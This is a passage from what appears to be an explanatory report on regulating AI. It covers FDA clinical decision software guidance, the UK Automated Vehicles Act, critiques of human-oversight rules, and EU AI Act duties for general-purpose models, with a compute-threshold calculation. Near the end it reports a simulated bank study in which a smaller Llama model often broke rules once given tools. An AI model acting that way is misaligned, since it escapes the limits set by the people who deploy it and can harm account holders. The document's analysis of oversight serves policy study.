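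Under the fourth criterion, software qualifies for lighter regulation only if the human using it can check its advice. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which inputs the software uses, how they developed and tested it, and what information about the patient is missing. Software that lists treatments for kidney failure can pass if doctors can see the guideline behind the list and how the patient fits it. In the FDA's counterexample, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests what to do after a mammogram. It fails because doctors can't see which variables influenced the suggestions or judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

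The FDA doesn't accept that software for urgent decisions meets the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for its advice. It also notes that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. A program that uses smoking, blood pressure and a blood test to predict a patient's future risk of heart trouble may escape regulation as a device, but it is a device if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

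An alarm for sepsis is therefore a device, and the FDA lists it as an example. Sepsis monitors are still allowed, but under the rules for devices the FDA can demand evidence that they are safe and effective. This classification fits what happened with the first Epic model, since a nurse who received a score had no practical way to work out how often the model was wrong.

AI Consult, the language model that checks notes in Nairobi, would be harder to classify if an American clinic used it. It comments on a clinician's plan, gives reasons and leaves the decision to the clinician. But a warning about an infant's low oxygen is urgent. The FDA also regulates software if nobody can verify that its recommendations come from well-understood and accepted sources, and such verification is difficult for a general language model.

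Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA moved the time limit from the third criterion to the fourth without defining "time-critical". A prediction for the next 24 hours counts as time-critical and one for the next year doesn't, but developers have to guess about many of the cases in between.

The FDA also assumes that clinicians who have time to review the advice will do so. A doctor with ten minutes for a patient and a full waiting room may still not read the studies behind a recommendation. The agency now says it won't enforce the device rules against otherwise acceptable software that offers only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. This spares doctors from reading pointless alternatives, but a single answer is easier to accept without thinking than a list.

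Consumer chatbots are the largest gap. The FDA says software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device and falls under its existing policies, but under some of those policies it chooses not to enforce the rules for low-risk products. Covington criticises the new guidance for still covering only tools for professionals. A company can also argue that it doesn't intend its general chatbot for diagnosis or treatment. Yet patients are much less able than doctors to review the basis for medical advice, so by the FDA's own reasoning, a chatbot that advises patients should need more evidence behind it than a tool that advises doctors.

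### Who answers for a self-driving car in Britain

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the human's limits by changing who is responsible. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A Tesla that its driver has to supervise can't qualify, however well it drives. Uber's test car in Tempe couldn't have qualified either, because Uber expected the operator to watch the road.

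Before a car can legally drive itself, the government has to authorise it, and a company has to take responsibility for how it drives. This "authorised self-driving entity" will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. If the company fails in its duties, the government can fine it, order it to fix the problem or withdraw the authorisation. It is a crime for the company to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, and the offence is more serious if a death or serious injury results.

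Some authorised cars will still need a person who can take over, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the car drives itself, this person is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. If the car runs a red light, the company is responsible. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

When the car needs the user to drive, it must issue a clear demand and allow time to respond. The immunity ends when that time runs out, so a user who falls asleep can still be prosecuted for what happens next. But the car must also cope safely if the user doesn't respond. Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX lacked this protection because it depended on the pilots responding correctly. Cars with no user-in-charge, such as robotaxis, need a licensed operator to deal with breakdowns and other problems during the journey.

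An earlier law, from 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian doesn't have to prove a defect in the software. In Florida, by contrast, the victims of George McGee's Tesla crash had to persuade a jury that the company shared the blame.

The Act also requires the government's safety principles to aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A comparison with average drivers, like Waymo's, can't show whether a car meets this standard, so regulators will need evidence beyond such comparisons, such as simulations and reviews of individual crashes.

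None of this helps a driver supervising a Level 2 system, who remains responsible for everything the car does. But the Act makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself when it isn't authorised to. In 2025, the government said it aimed to have the whole regulatory system running in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how well it works.

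### Do oversight rules protect anyone?

The British approach avoids a problem that critics see in laws like Article 14. Ben Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by legitimizing faulty algorithms without making them safer, because an agency can defend one by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

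In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a privacy practitioner named Walter describes the same attitude in companies, complaining that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is overseeing it.

Melanie Fink, a legal scholar who has written about Article 14, warns that the overseer can become a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The Tempe operator is a fair but imperfect example, because an attentive driver could have stopped in time. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber had made the car harder to supervise but never faced charges.

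There are still good arguments for keeping oversight rules. People sometimes catch a machine's mistakes, as a crew did on the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. When a person has the authority to reverse a decision, those it affects also have someone to appeal to. A rejected job applicant may need this even if the recruiter catches few errors unprompted.

Article 14 is also stricter than many of the policies Green criticises. It requires effective oversight, so a company can't comply just by employing someone to click "approve". In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Laux accepts that overseers can be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes designing oversight to account for this, for example by having several people decide together and by reviewing the overseers.

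The disagreement therefore depends a good deal on how regulators enforce the word "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses this problem. A regulator could check that a company has a stop button, a training course and a paragraph on automation bias in the manual. That would take little effort, and Green's criticism would apply in full. It could instead require the company to test its overseers with planted errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, under a normal workload. If an overseer caught only 5% of the errors, the company would struggle to present that person as a safeguard.

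Green's proposal is similar. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, he wants them to justify using it and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review and reject the plan. Requiring justification and evidence is compatible with Article 14 and would improve it. But testing cannot make oversight effective where a person has too little time to intervene. In those cases, the FDA and British approaches are more realistic because they require evidence about the machine or make a company answer for it.

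### Why the EU also regulates the model

Rules based on use are limited for general-purpose models, because developers don't know all their uses when they release them. The AI Act therefore regulates these models separately. Nannini and colleagues explain that if a software company builds a recruitment agent on another company's language model, the law treats the model and the agent as two objects, with one set of duties for the model's developer and another for the agent's provider.

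One reason for this division is that the same model can serve as an assistant, a monitor and an agent for thousands of companies. Most of those companies can't inspect its training data or retrain it. It is more efficient to make the developer check the model for dangerous flaws once than to make every customer do it.

The other reason is that some text is dangerous in itself. An assistant's user is always in the loop, but this is a safeguard only if the user wants to avoid harm. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon can ask the model how and then carry out the steps themselves, so the model can contribute to the harm without using any tools. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. A law that covered only agents and high-risk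 uses would not have addressed this danger.

According to William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, the basic duties in Article 53 apply at the level of the model. They include documenting the model and giving companies that build on it the information they need. Article 55 adds a second tier of duties for models with "systemic risk", whose developers must test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

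A model falls into the higher tier if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, or if the Commission designates it. A common approximation for the amount of computation is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. The version with 405 billion parameters therefore needed about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts it above the threshold. The version with 70 billion needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ and falls below it.

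The amount of computation used to train a model gives a reasonable first guess at whether it knows enough to help with a weapon, since models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, but it is a poor guide to what a model will do with tools. In Yu and colleagues' simulated bank, it was the smaller Llama model that often broke the rules once it had tools. A company that connected that model to real accounts would create a risk that the model's developer couldn't have measured without knowing which tools the company would provide and what limits it would set.
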